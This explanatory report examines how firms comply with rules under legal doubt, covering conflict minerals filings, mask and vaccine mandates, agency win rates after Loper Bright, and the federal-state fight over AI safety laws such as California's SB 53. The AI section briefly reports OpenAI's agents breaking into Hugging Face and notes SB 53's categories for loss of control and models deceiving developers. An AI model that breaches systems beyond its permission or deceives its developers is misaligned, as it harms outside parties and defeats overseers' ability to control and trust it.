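The conflict minerals rule has been in doubt for much longer. In a 2010 law, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, to make companies report on their use of tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours. The aim was to cut off money to armed groups. Under the SEC's 2012 rule, a company that needs these minerals for its products must ask where they came from and report the result every year. If the answer suggests they may have come from the region, the company must investigate further, a step known as due diligence.

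In April 2014, weeks before the first reports were due, a federal appeals court upheld most of the SEC's conflict minerals rule but held that the government could not force companies to declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". SEC staff then told companies that they needed an independent audit of their due diligence only if they chose to call a product conflict free. In April 2017, after the final judgment, the staff said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left due diligence out of their reports, though companies still had to file a basic report. In 2018 the SEC's chair said that staff statements did not bind the commission, so a company that relied on the 2017 statement still took some risk.

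The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted the companies that filed each year and published the figures in *Conflict Minerals* (2024).

| Year | Companies filing | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,321 | |
| 2015 | 1,283 | −38 |
| 2016 | 1,230 | −53 |
| 2017 | 1,165 | −65 |
| 2018 | 1,117 | −48 |
| 2019 | 1,083 | −34 |
| 2020 | 1,057 | −26 |
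| 2021 | 1,021 | −36 |
| 2022 | 1,005 | −16 |
| 2023 | 1,017 | +12 |

The number of companies filing fell by 24% in eight years, but the 2017 promise does not seem to have caused much of the decline. The largest annual drop came in 2017, when reports were due less than two months after the promise, but it was only 12 companies larger than the previous year's drop, and later drops were smaller. If companies had read the promise as permission to stop filing, the drops should have grown as the news spread.

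SEC officials attributed the decline to mergers, companies leaving the stock market and changes in what companies make. Some people in the industry, including a firm that helps companies file, told GAO that certain companies had stopped filing because they did not expect enforcement. The yearly count rules out a mass exit, but it cannot distinguish between these two explanations, which are both plausible.

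Companies also kept doing much of the work that the staff had stopped insisting on. GAO estimated from a random sample of 100 reports that 94% of the companies filing in 2023 had carried out due diligence, compared with 78% in 2020. The margin of error is up to ten percentage points, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. An industry representative told GAO that companies continue because they face market pressure and fear losing business. European Union rules on the same minerals took effect in January 2021, and some companies now report on the regions those rules cover. Customers and a second regulator can therefore keep a practice going after the first regulator stops insisting on it.

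Audits are the exception, with only seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 submitting one. Another 114 cited the SEC's guidance as their reason for not doing so. GAO (2016) counted only ten companies filing audits in the rule's early years. SEC staff had lifted most of the requirement before the first reports were due, so companies had no established habit of auditing to abandon. Audits are also expensive, and customers who want to know that a supplier has asked about its minerals may not care whether an accountant checked the process. After the 2014 ruling, companies no longer had to make the claim that would trigger an audit, and none of the companies in GAO's sample made it.

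This gap period shows no sign of ending. The 2026 reports were due on 1 June, and the promise not to enforce the due diligence provisions was still in effect, according to Skadden's *Conflict minerals disclosures due June 1, 2026* (2026).

### What a count leaves out

A filing count does not distinguish careful reports from empty ones. This is a serious problem for the conflict minerals rule, because the 2017 promise concerned the contents of the reports. Every company could have deleted its due diligence section that year without changing the total. GAO had to read the reports to find out that most had not. It also found that 62% of the companies that investigated further in 2023 could not say where their minerals came from. Some had tried hard and failed, since suppliers may be many steps removed from the mine and often return incomplete surveys. Others may have only sent out a standard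 questionnaire, but their reports can look much the same as those of companies that tried hard.

The count of 134 reports on the California docket has a similar problem. It overstates how many companies did what SB 261 would have required, though it also misses those that published elsewhere. About a third of the companies in PwC's review said they had left out disclosures that the law's reporting framework recommends, such as emissions or an analysis of different climate scenarios. Only 13% quantified the financial effects of climate risk, the subject of the law. Some companies wrote that their reports would probably change once reporting became mandatory.

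Counts also miss companies that never complied. The records show when a company stops filing, but they don't reveal one that never filed unless the government knows it should have. The SEC relies largely on companies to decide for themselves whether the minerals rule covers them, and GAO's yearly totals don't include an estimate of how many should have filed. If 2,000 companies had a duty to report in 2014, about a third of them were already not filing three years before the staff's 2017 promise. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2023) notes that members of the public can report non-filers to the SEC, but they would first have to know what metals a company uses.

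FinCEN did estimate how many companies had to file ownership reports. By that estimate, about 70% had still not filed before the court ruling, eleven months after the duty began and one month before the deadline. Comparing the number of filings before and after the ruling cannot show what these companies would have done if the judge had ruled the other way.

### Masks and vaccines

Some firms have dropped a duty almost as soon as a court allowed it. From February 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention required masks on planes, trains and buses. On 18 April 2022 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal trial judge in Florida, cancelled the order nationwide, holding that the agency had exceeded its powers. The federal body that enforced the order at airports stopped enforcing it that evening. Within hours United, Delta, American, Southwest and other airlines had made masks optional,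 and some crews told passengers mid-flight that they could take them off.

The airlines' chief executives had asked the president in March to lift the mask order, which was due to expire on 3 May anyway. Enforcing it was also unpleasant. The aviation regulator received nearly 6,000 reports of unruly passengers in 2021, more than two thirds of them about masks. The airlines could end the policy with an announcement, had no equipment or finished paperwork that gave them a reason to keep it, and ran little risk of later punishment. The Justice Department appealed two days after the ruling but did not ask for a stay.

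But the same airlines had required masks on their own initiative in May 2020, about nine months before any federal order, because frightened passengers would not fly otherwise. By 2022 many passengers wanted the requirement dropped. Voluntary compliance that depends on customers can therefore end when customers change their minds, whatever the law requires.

Public transport bodies responded less uniformly. New York's transit authority kept its mask requirement because a state rule still applied. BART, the Bay Area's rail system, stopped requiring masks after the ruling, but its board adopted its own requirement ten days later.

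Employers responded differently when the Supreme Court blocked a federal vaccination rule in January 2022. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, had ordered companies with at least 100 workers to require either vaccination or weekly testing, which covered about 84 million people. An appeals court suspended the rule in November 2021, another court revived it in December, and the Supreme Court blocked it on 13 January, three days after the agency began to enforce its first requirements. Starbucks dropped its vaccine-or-test policy within a week, less than a month after announcing it, and General Electric suspended its own. Citigroup went ahead with its vaccination deadline, which fell the day after the ruling. Carhartt, a maker of work clothes, kept its requirement and faced calls for a boycott. United Airlines also kept its requirement, which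 it had introduced the previous summer.

The companies that kept their policies generally had reasons other than the federal rule, such as staff illness or a wish to reopen offices. Starbucks had presented its policy as a response to the rule, so the ruling removed its main reason. In a survey by the consulting firm WTW late in 2021, about a quarter of employers already required vaccination or planned to do so regardless of the rule, and about a third said they would require it only if the rule took effect. State laws against vaccine requirements also contributed to the split. Florida, for example, had restricted such requirements in private companies, so a national employer that kept its policy could be breaking state law there.

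The employers that made the news were mostly famous, and a company with 150 workers could drop its testing plans without telling anyone outside. The announcements therefore show that large employers responded differently, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how many acted like Starbucks and how many like Citigroup.

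## Surveys and court data after the end of Chevron deference

In every episode so far, a court, an agency or a rival government put particular duties in doubt, such as a premium tax or a mask order. The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* on 28 June 2024 weakened the legal footing of many federal rules at once by ending Chevron deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. It suspended none of those rules, so regulated firms had the same duties as before but a somewhat better chance of defeating them in court.

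### What the ruling changed

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers they had to carry on some voyages. Two appeals courts had relied on Chevron to uphold the rule, and the Supreme Court threw out both judgments by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a statute has a single best meaning and that judges must find it themselves, even when the text is unclear.

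The ruling left much of the existing law in place. Judges may still consider an agency's view, and they must respect a statute that gives an agency discretion. Existing rules stay in force until a court cancels them or an agency repeals them. The justices sent the dispute over the fishing rule back to the lower courts without cancelling the rule. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron also stand, and a court cannot overturn one merely because it relied on Chevron.

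Lower courts disagree about how much those earlier decisions protect. In the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), Ryan Mulvey of the foundation, a free-market group that supported the ruling, describes two open questions. One is whether an old decision protects only the rule that the court upheld or also the reading of the statute behind it. The other is whether the protection covers appeals court decisions as well as the Supreme Court's own.

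Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Court decided *Corner Post*, which lets new firms challenge old rules. The challenger opposed a Federal Reserve cap on the fees that merchants pay banks for debit card transactions. According to Jenner & Block's *End of an Era*, it sued ten years after the cap took effect. Another court had already upheld the cap as a reasonable reading of the statute. Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court's Double Hammer to Agencies* (2024) points out that the two rulings together give firms a chance to reopen agency positions that courts had upheld by deferring to the agency.

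Chief Justice Roberts expected the end of Chevron to make the law more stable. Under Chevron, an agency could change its reading of a statute after each election, which he said left firms in an "eternal fog of uncertainty". Bressman and Stack's *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (2025) examines two decades of regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld under Chevron, and finds that agencies seldom reversed them. Firms had therefore suffered less from reversals than the Court supposed, and the ruling may have replaced a modest source of uncertainty with a larger one.

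### How often agencies win

Courts cited *Loper Bright* more than 400 times in its first six months. In *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, Craig (2025) analysed all the citing decisions from the Supreme Court (10), the federal appeals courts (111) and the state courts (28). For the federal trial courts, Craig used the legal database Westlaw to find the 121 decisions that discussed the ruling seriously, and left out about 150 that only mentioned it.

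For lower federal court decisions, Craig recorded whether the government's reading or use of the statute survived in full, in part or not at all. Craig also recorded the type of case, such as a challenge to a rule, an appeal from an agency's order or a prisoner's petition, and whether the judge explicitly discussed the agency's authority. Craig concedes that it is not always clear whether a judge objected to an agency's power or only to its reading of the law.

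Agencies usually lost direct challenges to new rules. Courts fully upheld the rule in six decisions and suspended it, cancelled it or sent it back in 31 (84%). Agencies did much better with orders, such as permits and enforcement decisions, winning 54 cases and losing 22 at least in part. Excluding criminal and prisoner cases, the government won 62.8% of the time.

The 84% figure overstates the danger to a typical new rule. It leaves out rules that nobody challenged, can include several decisions about one unpopular rule, and counts a temporary block the same as a final cancellation. Craig also thinks courts would have overturned many of these rules without *Loper Bright*.

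Older rules fared better. Courts upheld them in other kinds of cases, most often private lawsuits over matters such as overtime pay. Craig suggests that judges hesitate to upset arrangements people have long relied on, and cites cases in which courts declined to change the established treatment of cell phones under telephone marketing law. If Craig is right, widespread compliance helps a rule survive, because cancelling it disrupts more businesses. The evidence comes from only three groups of cases, and Craig calls it weak in one of them.

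Later counts cover longer periods. *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, published in June 2026 by the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, covers 91 federal decisions from about the first 14 months after the ruling. *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg 'Tsunami,' Legal Experts Say* (Shaw, 2026) reports a figure that Lindsay Clayton, a Justice Department lawyer, gave at a tax conference in January. The largest count for the years before the ruling is *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, which covers appeals court decisions that cited Chevron.

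| Source | What it counts | Period | Agencies won |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* | 1,558 agency readings of statutes | 2003–2013 | 71% |
| Craig | Civil cases of all kinds | June–December 2024 | 62.8% |
| Craig | Direct challenges to new rules | June–December 2024 | 16% |
| Center for Progressive Reform | Whether the agency's reading of the statute prevailed | About 14 months from June 2024 | 57% |
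| Shaw, quoting Clayton | Agency win rates in general | To January 2026 | About 60% |

General counts since the ruling agree fairly well, putting agencies' win rate at around 60%, but there is disagreement about the rate under Chevron. The Center compares its 57% with about 70% under Chevron and sees a significant fall, while Clayton said the rate had held steady. The older study helps explain the difference. Appeals courts applied Chevron in 77% of the cases it covers, and agencies won almost 25 percentage points more often when courts did so. That implies a win rate of about 77% with deference and a little over half without it. Since 2024, agencies have won about as often as they once did when judges declined to defer, or slightly more often. Mulvey accepts the Center's figures and argues that a 57% win rate is to be expected now that agencies can no longer stretch their statutes.

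With only 91 decisions, chance alone could move the Center's figure by about ten percentage points either way. Win rates also don't show changes in which disputes reach a judge. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Implications of Law, Policy, and Federal Agency Decision-Making* (2025), Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the federal road safety agency, expected agency lawyers to become more cautious. If agencies write rules that are easier to defend in court while firms bring more speculative lawsuits, the win rate could stay at 60% even though the ruling had greatly changed how both behave.

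A firm's chance of winning in court also depends on its judges. Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests* (2026) covers appeals from the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes over unions. Since March 2021 the board has won 81% of its cases before panels with a majority of Democratic appointees, 70% before panels with a majority of Republican appointees, and 62% before panels made up entirely of Republican appointees.

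The earlier calculation of when compliance pays shows roughly how such odds should affect firms' conduct. The firm in that example could save $1 million by ignoring a duty and faced an expected penalty of $2 million when nobody disputed the regulator's power. If the regulator's chance in court falls from 71% to 57%, the expected penalty falls from $1.42 million to $1.14 million, and the firm still complies. No court order protects it while the question is open, so a regulator that wins can punish everything the firm did during that time. Most rules never reach a court, so an ordinary rule is much safer than these percentages suggest. But at the 16% survival rate for new rules under direct challenge, the expected penalty is only about $320,000, and the firm has good reason to delay complying. Firms can therefore be expected to keep their existing compliance programmes and hesitate over new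 rules.

### What firms and their advisers say

The most widely available survey is in the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's 2025 report on litigation trends. Among the in-house lawyers and heads of litigation whose companies are subject to US regulation, 73% expected more uncertainty in regulated industries. They worried mainly that courts in different regions would read the same statute differently. The average number of regulatory proceedings per company rose from 3.9 in 2023 to 4.4 in 2024, and the share of companies with at least one rose from 61% to 70%.

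None of this evidence measures compliance. A company can expect more uncertainty and still follow every rule as before. The rise in proceedings covers all of 2024, including the nearly six months before the Court ruled. Norton Rose Fulbright also sells help with regulatory disputes, so it benefits when companies feel uncertain, although the same article reports that most appeals court decisions in the first six months after the ruling upheld the agency.

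Six health care lawyers described their clients' behaviour to Freeman (2025) for *Effects of Loper Bright Uncertain One Year After Ruling*, an article in a magazine for hospital risk managers. Douglas Grimm said that the vast majority of providers had compliance plans in place and "haven't rushed to change" them. Khaled John Klele did not believe that providers had become indifferent to compliance or were designing their programmes in the hope of relying on *Loper Bright* later. Ramzy Ladah reported more requests for legal opinions, even on fairly routine questions.

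These lawyers have an interest in what they tell a reporter. Ladah's account of rising demand for legal opinions is good advertising. Grimm's report of unchanged programmes is more credible because it gives providers no reason to hire anyone, but a lawyer would be unlikely to say publicly that clients had stopped following Medicare rules. The accounting firm Plante Moran was in a similar position when it told clients in *Loper Bright, Chevron, and the future of tax rules* (2024) that the ruling was unlikely to change individual tax positions or filings soon. All these accounts are consistent with the prediction that firms will keep established programmes, but none includes figures.

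Firms may be changing their behaviour in ways outsiders cannot see. Lawrence Vernaglia told Freeman that compliance officers discuss "every single day" what to do when a provider discovers that it has breached a Medicare rule and suspects that the rule goes beyond the statute. The provider can report the breach, challenge the rule, or say nothing. A hospital could therefore report fewer breaches without changing its written compliance programme.

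Other providers have gone to court. Fifty-three California hospitals challenged a policy that raised Medicare payments to hospitals in low-wage areas, saying it had cost them $3.8 million. An appeals court held that the health department had exceeded its authority. The hospitals could not quietly ignore the policy, because the government made the payments.

The end of Chevron deference can also hurt firms that followed an agency's rules. *Strange Bedfellows* (D'Amico, 2025) describes a lawsuit by Edwin George Duffus, an uninsured worker who spent 12 days in a Maine hospital and alleges that it discharged him while his condition was still unstable. The hospital apparently relied on a federal agency's long-standing interpretation of the law on emergency treatment, but the judge rejected that interpretation and held that the agency had exceeded its authority. When an agency interprets a statute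 in industry's favour, firms can no longer count on its rule as a defence against private lawsuits.

Tax works differently because private parties rarely have standing to challenge a regulation that is too generous to taxpayers. A company can rely on a doubtful regulation that lowers its taxes and contest one that doesn't.

Some compliance officers are changing the reasons they give for their controls. Rob Tull, who runs a compliance consultancy, told D'Amico that they link critical controls to the statute, so that the controls still have a legal basis if a court strikes down the regulation. A bank, for example, might work out which of its money-laundering checks the Bank Secrecy Act itself requires and which rest on Treasury guidance about cryptocurrency. Tull also said that a company that buys several years of compliance services may pay for something it does not need, but one that cancels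 too early loses its protection if the rule survives. The power company deciding whether to build a scrubber faces the same problem on a larger scale. A shorter contract is one way to keep the choice open.

### Agencies turn against their own rules

From early 2025, agencies themselves cast doubt on many rules. An executive order in February required them to identify their unlawful regulations. A presidential memorandum of 9 April, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (2025), directed them to give priority to rules that were unlawful under ten recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*. According to *Trump Directs Agencies to Quickly Repeal Unlawful Regulations, Without Notice-and-Comment* (2025), agencies were to use a "good cause" exception to skip the usual step of publishing a proposal and inviting comments. D'Amico reports that in October the White House budget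 office set deadlines of 14 and 28 days for reviewing such repeals.

In September 2025 the EPA asked an appeals court to cancel the agency's drinking water limits for four PFAS, which are long-lasting industrial chemicals. It said its earlier reading of the statute was not the best one. The court let other parties defend the limits in the agency's place. Water companies are therefore formally bound by limits that their regulator considers unlawful, and judges who may disagree with the regulator will decide whether the limits stand.

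Courts apply the same test to repeals as to new rules. Crowell & Moring pointed out in 2024 that the ruling favours neither party, since a court must also set aside a deregulatory action that rests on a poor reading of the statute. A firm that dismantles its controls after a hasty repeal could find the rule back in force. Agencies that are still writing rules have adapted to the ruling. Shamik Trivedi, a Treasury lawyer, said at the January 2026 conference that the department now explains its legal authority at the start of a new regulation.

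The SEC dropped a case in which a court might have ruled on its powers. Its liquidity rule, adopted in 2016, bars a mutual fund from buying assets that are hard to sell quickly if the purchase would bring its holdings of such assets above 15% of the fund's value. In 2023 the SEC brought its first case under the rule, against Pinnacle Advisors, two of its officers and two trustees of a fund it advised. Simpson Thacher's *SEC Drops First-Ever Liquidity Rule Suit Against Mutual Fund Adviser* (2025) reports that the SEC alleged the fund had kept between 21% and 26% of its assets in such investments for a year. Pinnacle argued that Congress had never authorized the SEC to write liquidity rules for funds.

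After *Loper Bright*, the judge asked for new arguments, and Pinnacle filed a stronger version of its case in April 2025. A month later, the two sides told the court they had agreed in principle on a resolution. The SEC (2025) announced on 11 July that it was dropping the case permanently, "in the exercise of its discretion and as a policy matter".

Simpson Thacher suggests that the SEC might avoid further cases under the rule to keep courts from striking it down. The timing fits, but the SEC may simply have been dropping cases under its new leadership. The law firm lists 11 other cases that the agency abandoned between February and May, none of them about liquidity. The rule remains in force, and nobody has settled whether it is valid. Aderton, Kelly and Ward (2025), in *Liquidity Rule Compliance Still Vital Even After SEC Dismissal*, told funds a month later to keep complying. The dismissal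 protects only the defendants in that case, and a later commission could sue another fund.

### Measuring what firms did

Nobody appears to have published a sound study of how firms' emissions, safety violations or compliance spending changed after June 2024. The nearest attempt, a student's blog post titled *Loper Bright Event Study* (Lee 2024), examined share prices in five heavily regulated industries, namely health care, insurance, pharmaceuticals, energy and telecommunications. Lee estimated from the preceding months how each industry's shares normally moved with the whole American stock market, then looked for unusual movements in the ten trading days around the decision, and did the same for the day the Court agreed to hear the case. Neither test showed a clear effect, and Lee concluded that investors did not expect the ruling to change these industries' prospects much.

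The test is too blunt to support that conclusion. Joe Biden and Donald Trump held their first campaign debate the evening before the decision, which changed the odds of the election. Lee argues that this would tend to create a false effect rather than hide a real one, because investors expected Trump to deregulate. But political news can push industries in different directions. *How Election Shocks Impact Markets* (2025) found that when Trump won in November, energy and defence shares rose by 4% to 5% and clean energy shares fell by 6.5%. An industry index also averages companies that gain from losing a rule with companies that the rule protects.

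Share prices respond to Supreme Court decisions with an obvious winner or loser. *Law on the Market* (2015) records that shares in Limelight, an internet company, rose more than 25% relative to the market in two days after a patent ruling. *Loper Bright* had no such obvious winner or loser. Even a sound study of share prices would measure expected profits, which can rise without any firm breaking a rule.

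The ruling that ended Chevron deference covered every federal agency on the same day, so a study of firms' conduct has no unaffected agency to use for comparison. *Legal Analysis, Policy Analysis, and the Price of Deference* describes the same difficulty in studying Chevron itself. It addresses the problem by using *Mayo*, a 2011 decision that confirmed Chevron deference for tax regulations, to test the effects of deference on tax rules.

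To study the effects of the 2024 ruling, researchers could compare rules instead of agencies. Some rules depended heavily on deference because they rested on an agency's reading of unclear text and no court had upheld them. Others were safer because Congress had clearly delegated the decision or a court had already upheld the rule. Many plants are subject to both kinds, so researchers could check whether the same plant became less careful about the rules that depended on deference than about the safer ones. Lawyers would have to sort the rules using only documents from before the ruling, without seeing the data on conduct. That data should come from automatic monitors where possible, since recorded violations also fall when inspectors visit less often.

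The study would have to end before the February 2025 order that told agencies to look for unlawful rules, because after it the rules most exposed to *Loper Bright* were also the ones agencies were most likely to repeal or stop enforcing. Ending at the November 2024 election would be safer still, because firms could foresee the change of policy from then on. That leaves a little over four months after the ruling, which is long enough to detect a plant running its pollution controls less often but too short to show much about cancelled investment. The researchers would need a great many plants because the expected effect is small.

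Company accounts are another possible source of evidence. Eric Fader, a tax lawyer, told CFO Dive that the ruling changes how a finance chief decides whether to take a disputed tax position, and companies must report uncertain positions. But the reported amounts could rise or fall, because a company that defies more regulations has to set aside more, while one that now expects to beat a regulation in court can set aside less.

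Under the liquidity rule, funds must notify the SEC when they exceed the 15% limit, so the SEC could compare the number of notices from before and after it dropped the Pinnacle case. But a fund that ignores the limit may also ignore the notice requirement, and the SEC alleged that Pinnacle's fund had ignored both.

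## The US dispute over who may regulate AI developers

The end of Chevron deference gave firms better arguments against federal agencies. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are in a different position because states wrote the laws that target them, and the federal government is the main challenger of those laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from AI. Congress has passed none, and President Trump has told his officials to fight state AI laws in court.

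### How the states came to regulate first

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the bar to federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar, so states remained free to legislate.

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill stricter than the one he later signed. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, the vetoed bill would have required a way to shut a dangerous model down completely and placed duties on companies that supply computing power as well as on developers. Later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed one of them, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

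SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) sets out what the law requires:

- Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially changed model, with the release date, the intended uses and a way for users to get in touch.
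- A large developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how the company assesses catastrophic risk, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and controls its own use of its models. The company must review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days.
- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
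- No frontier developer may retaliate against staff who report safety risks or breaches of the law, and large ones must offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that the law creates no new liability for harm that AI causes. However, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the burden of proof then shifts to the employer.

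SB 53 lets developers set most of the standard they must meet. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that a developer need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The duty to report incidents is also narrow. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a state emergency official told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, though a separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk.

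California can also use older laws. The state's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, and the caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and nuisance law but does not mention SB 53. Those general laws would remain in place if a court struck down SB 53.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and has no whistleblower rules. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that goes further by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own policies.

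### The order of 11 December 2025

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) memo created it on 9 January. The Commerce Department had until 11 March to list "onerous" state laws for the task force. The only state law the order named was Colorado's, on discrimination by algorithms, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

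The federal government also used funding to put pressure on states. States on the Commerce list could lose part of their broadband funding, and Trump asked agencies to consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law during the grant period. Such a promise would resemble a standstill agreement, except that the state would make it with the federal government instead of the developer. Developers would still have a legal duty to comply, and one that didn't might face enforcement for that period after the grant ended.

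The White House said it would leave alone state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. States do not seem to have been deterred from regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, quotes a privacy group's policy director as saying that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously.

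None of this changed what developers must do. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, and no statute gives the president power to cancel state laws on AI. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* concludes that state requirements stand until a court blocks them or Congress preempts them. The administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws in March 2026, which suggests that those laws were still in force.

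The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, goes further and argues that no president *or agency* can erase a state AI law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The claim about agencies is slightly too strong, because Congress can give them power to displace state law. Trump's order asked the communications and consumer protection regulators to look for such powers. But the statutes they would have to rely on do not mention frontier AI, and since *Loper Bright* a court would interpret those statutes for itself.

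### Legal theories the government can still use

With no statute to enforce, the task force has to argue that state laws violate the Constitution or conflict with existing federal law. *The Coming AI Preemption War*, an analysis by the law firm Manatt, calls such theories powerful in the abstract but "fragile or untested in application". How well each theory works depends heavily on the state law being challenged.

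The commerce clause bars states from discriminating against interstate trade, as insurers argued in the 1940s. SB 53 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco, so the federal government would have to argue that the law burdens trade too heavily or regulates conduct in other states. The Supreme Court was unreceptive to that argument in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from outside the state.

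Manatt expects the government to argue that state rules on a model's outputs restrict free speech, and it names SB 53 as a possible target. SB 53 does not regulate outputs, so the better argument against it is that it forces developers to speak about their own risks. A November 2026 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial judges in California, helps both sides. The court blocked the state's requirement for climate risk reports as too subjective but let the state require companies to report their own emissions. A safety framework resembles both kinds of disclosure. It is mostly a factual account of what a company does, which helps California, but it also requires the company to discuss catastrophic risks, on which experts disagree.

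A closer test may come from the challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data. A trial judge refused to block the law, and the state is now defending that decision in the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. If xAI wins there, SB 53's publication duties will look much weaker.

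The theory the Justice Department has pleaded, in one of the lawsuits over AI laws in Colorado and Minnesota, is equal protection. It objected that Colorado's law exempts algorithms meant to promote diversity or redress past discrimination and so, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg summarises the claim, authorises discrimination by race and sex. SB 53 has no comparable exemption.

The remaining ground for preemption is conflict with federal law. Courts can strike down a state law that obstructs a federal one, even if Congress never mentioned preemption, but there is hardly any federal law on frontier safety to obstruct. This could change quickly. Even a modest federal statute on testing AI models would give the government grounds to argue that state laws conflict with it, whether or not Congress meant to displace them.

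The free speech theory threatens SB 53 more than the other three theories do. Even if a free speech challenge succeeded, it would probably remove the duty to publish but leave the incident reporting and whistleblower rules, which don't require anyone to make public statements.

### Bills that would settle it

Only Congress can end the dispute for every state at once. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page House draft. For three years, it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on the use of models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Large developers would owe similar duties to the federal government, with penalties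 of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could still enforce those duties.

The three-year limit resembles the pause Congress gave insurers in 1945, when it suspended federal antitrust law so that states could regulate. The House draft would instead suspend state law, which would return after three years unless Congress legislated again. Developers would face a second period of uncertainty as the deadline approached, and a developer that had dismantled its Illinois audit in the first year might have to rebuild it in the fourth.

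A Senate proposal was tougher on developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block a release it judged unsafe, subject to appeal in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee offered her own catastrophic-risk plan, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

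House plans from November 2026 would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal law instead of preempting them. Developers would then have to meet a federal minimum and, in some states, stricter requirements.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but sees a better chance of a federal standard. Trump can veto any bill until January 2029 and has asked for preemption, so the most likely compromise is some preemption in return for real federal duties. A bill that only preempts state laws now has very little chance of passing. A developer that hoped to outlast SB 53 should therefore expect its replacement to be at least as demanding, which makes abandoning a safety framework riskier than it was in the summer.

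### One national rule or many

The administration argues for a single rule mostly on grounds of cost. The Justice Department memo quotes Trump's complaint about "50 different regulatory regimes" that burden start-ups in particular. This objection is fair when applied to broad laws on AI in hiring or lending, but weak when applied to the frontier laws. SB 53's heaviest duties do not apply to a start-up with revenue below $500 million. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, and found the same four elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. So far, a developer can comply with both California's and New York's laws by meeting the shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

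A better argument for federal authority is that a company trains one model and sells it everywhere. It will not train a separate version for Illinois, so the strictest large state sets the rule for the country, and people in the other 49 states have no vote on it. Some of the testing also requires knowledge that no state office has, such as how nuclear weapons work. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. A power to block a release, like the one in the Senate draft, makes sense only if a single government holds it.

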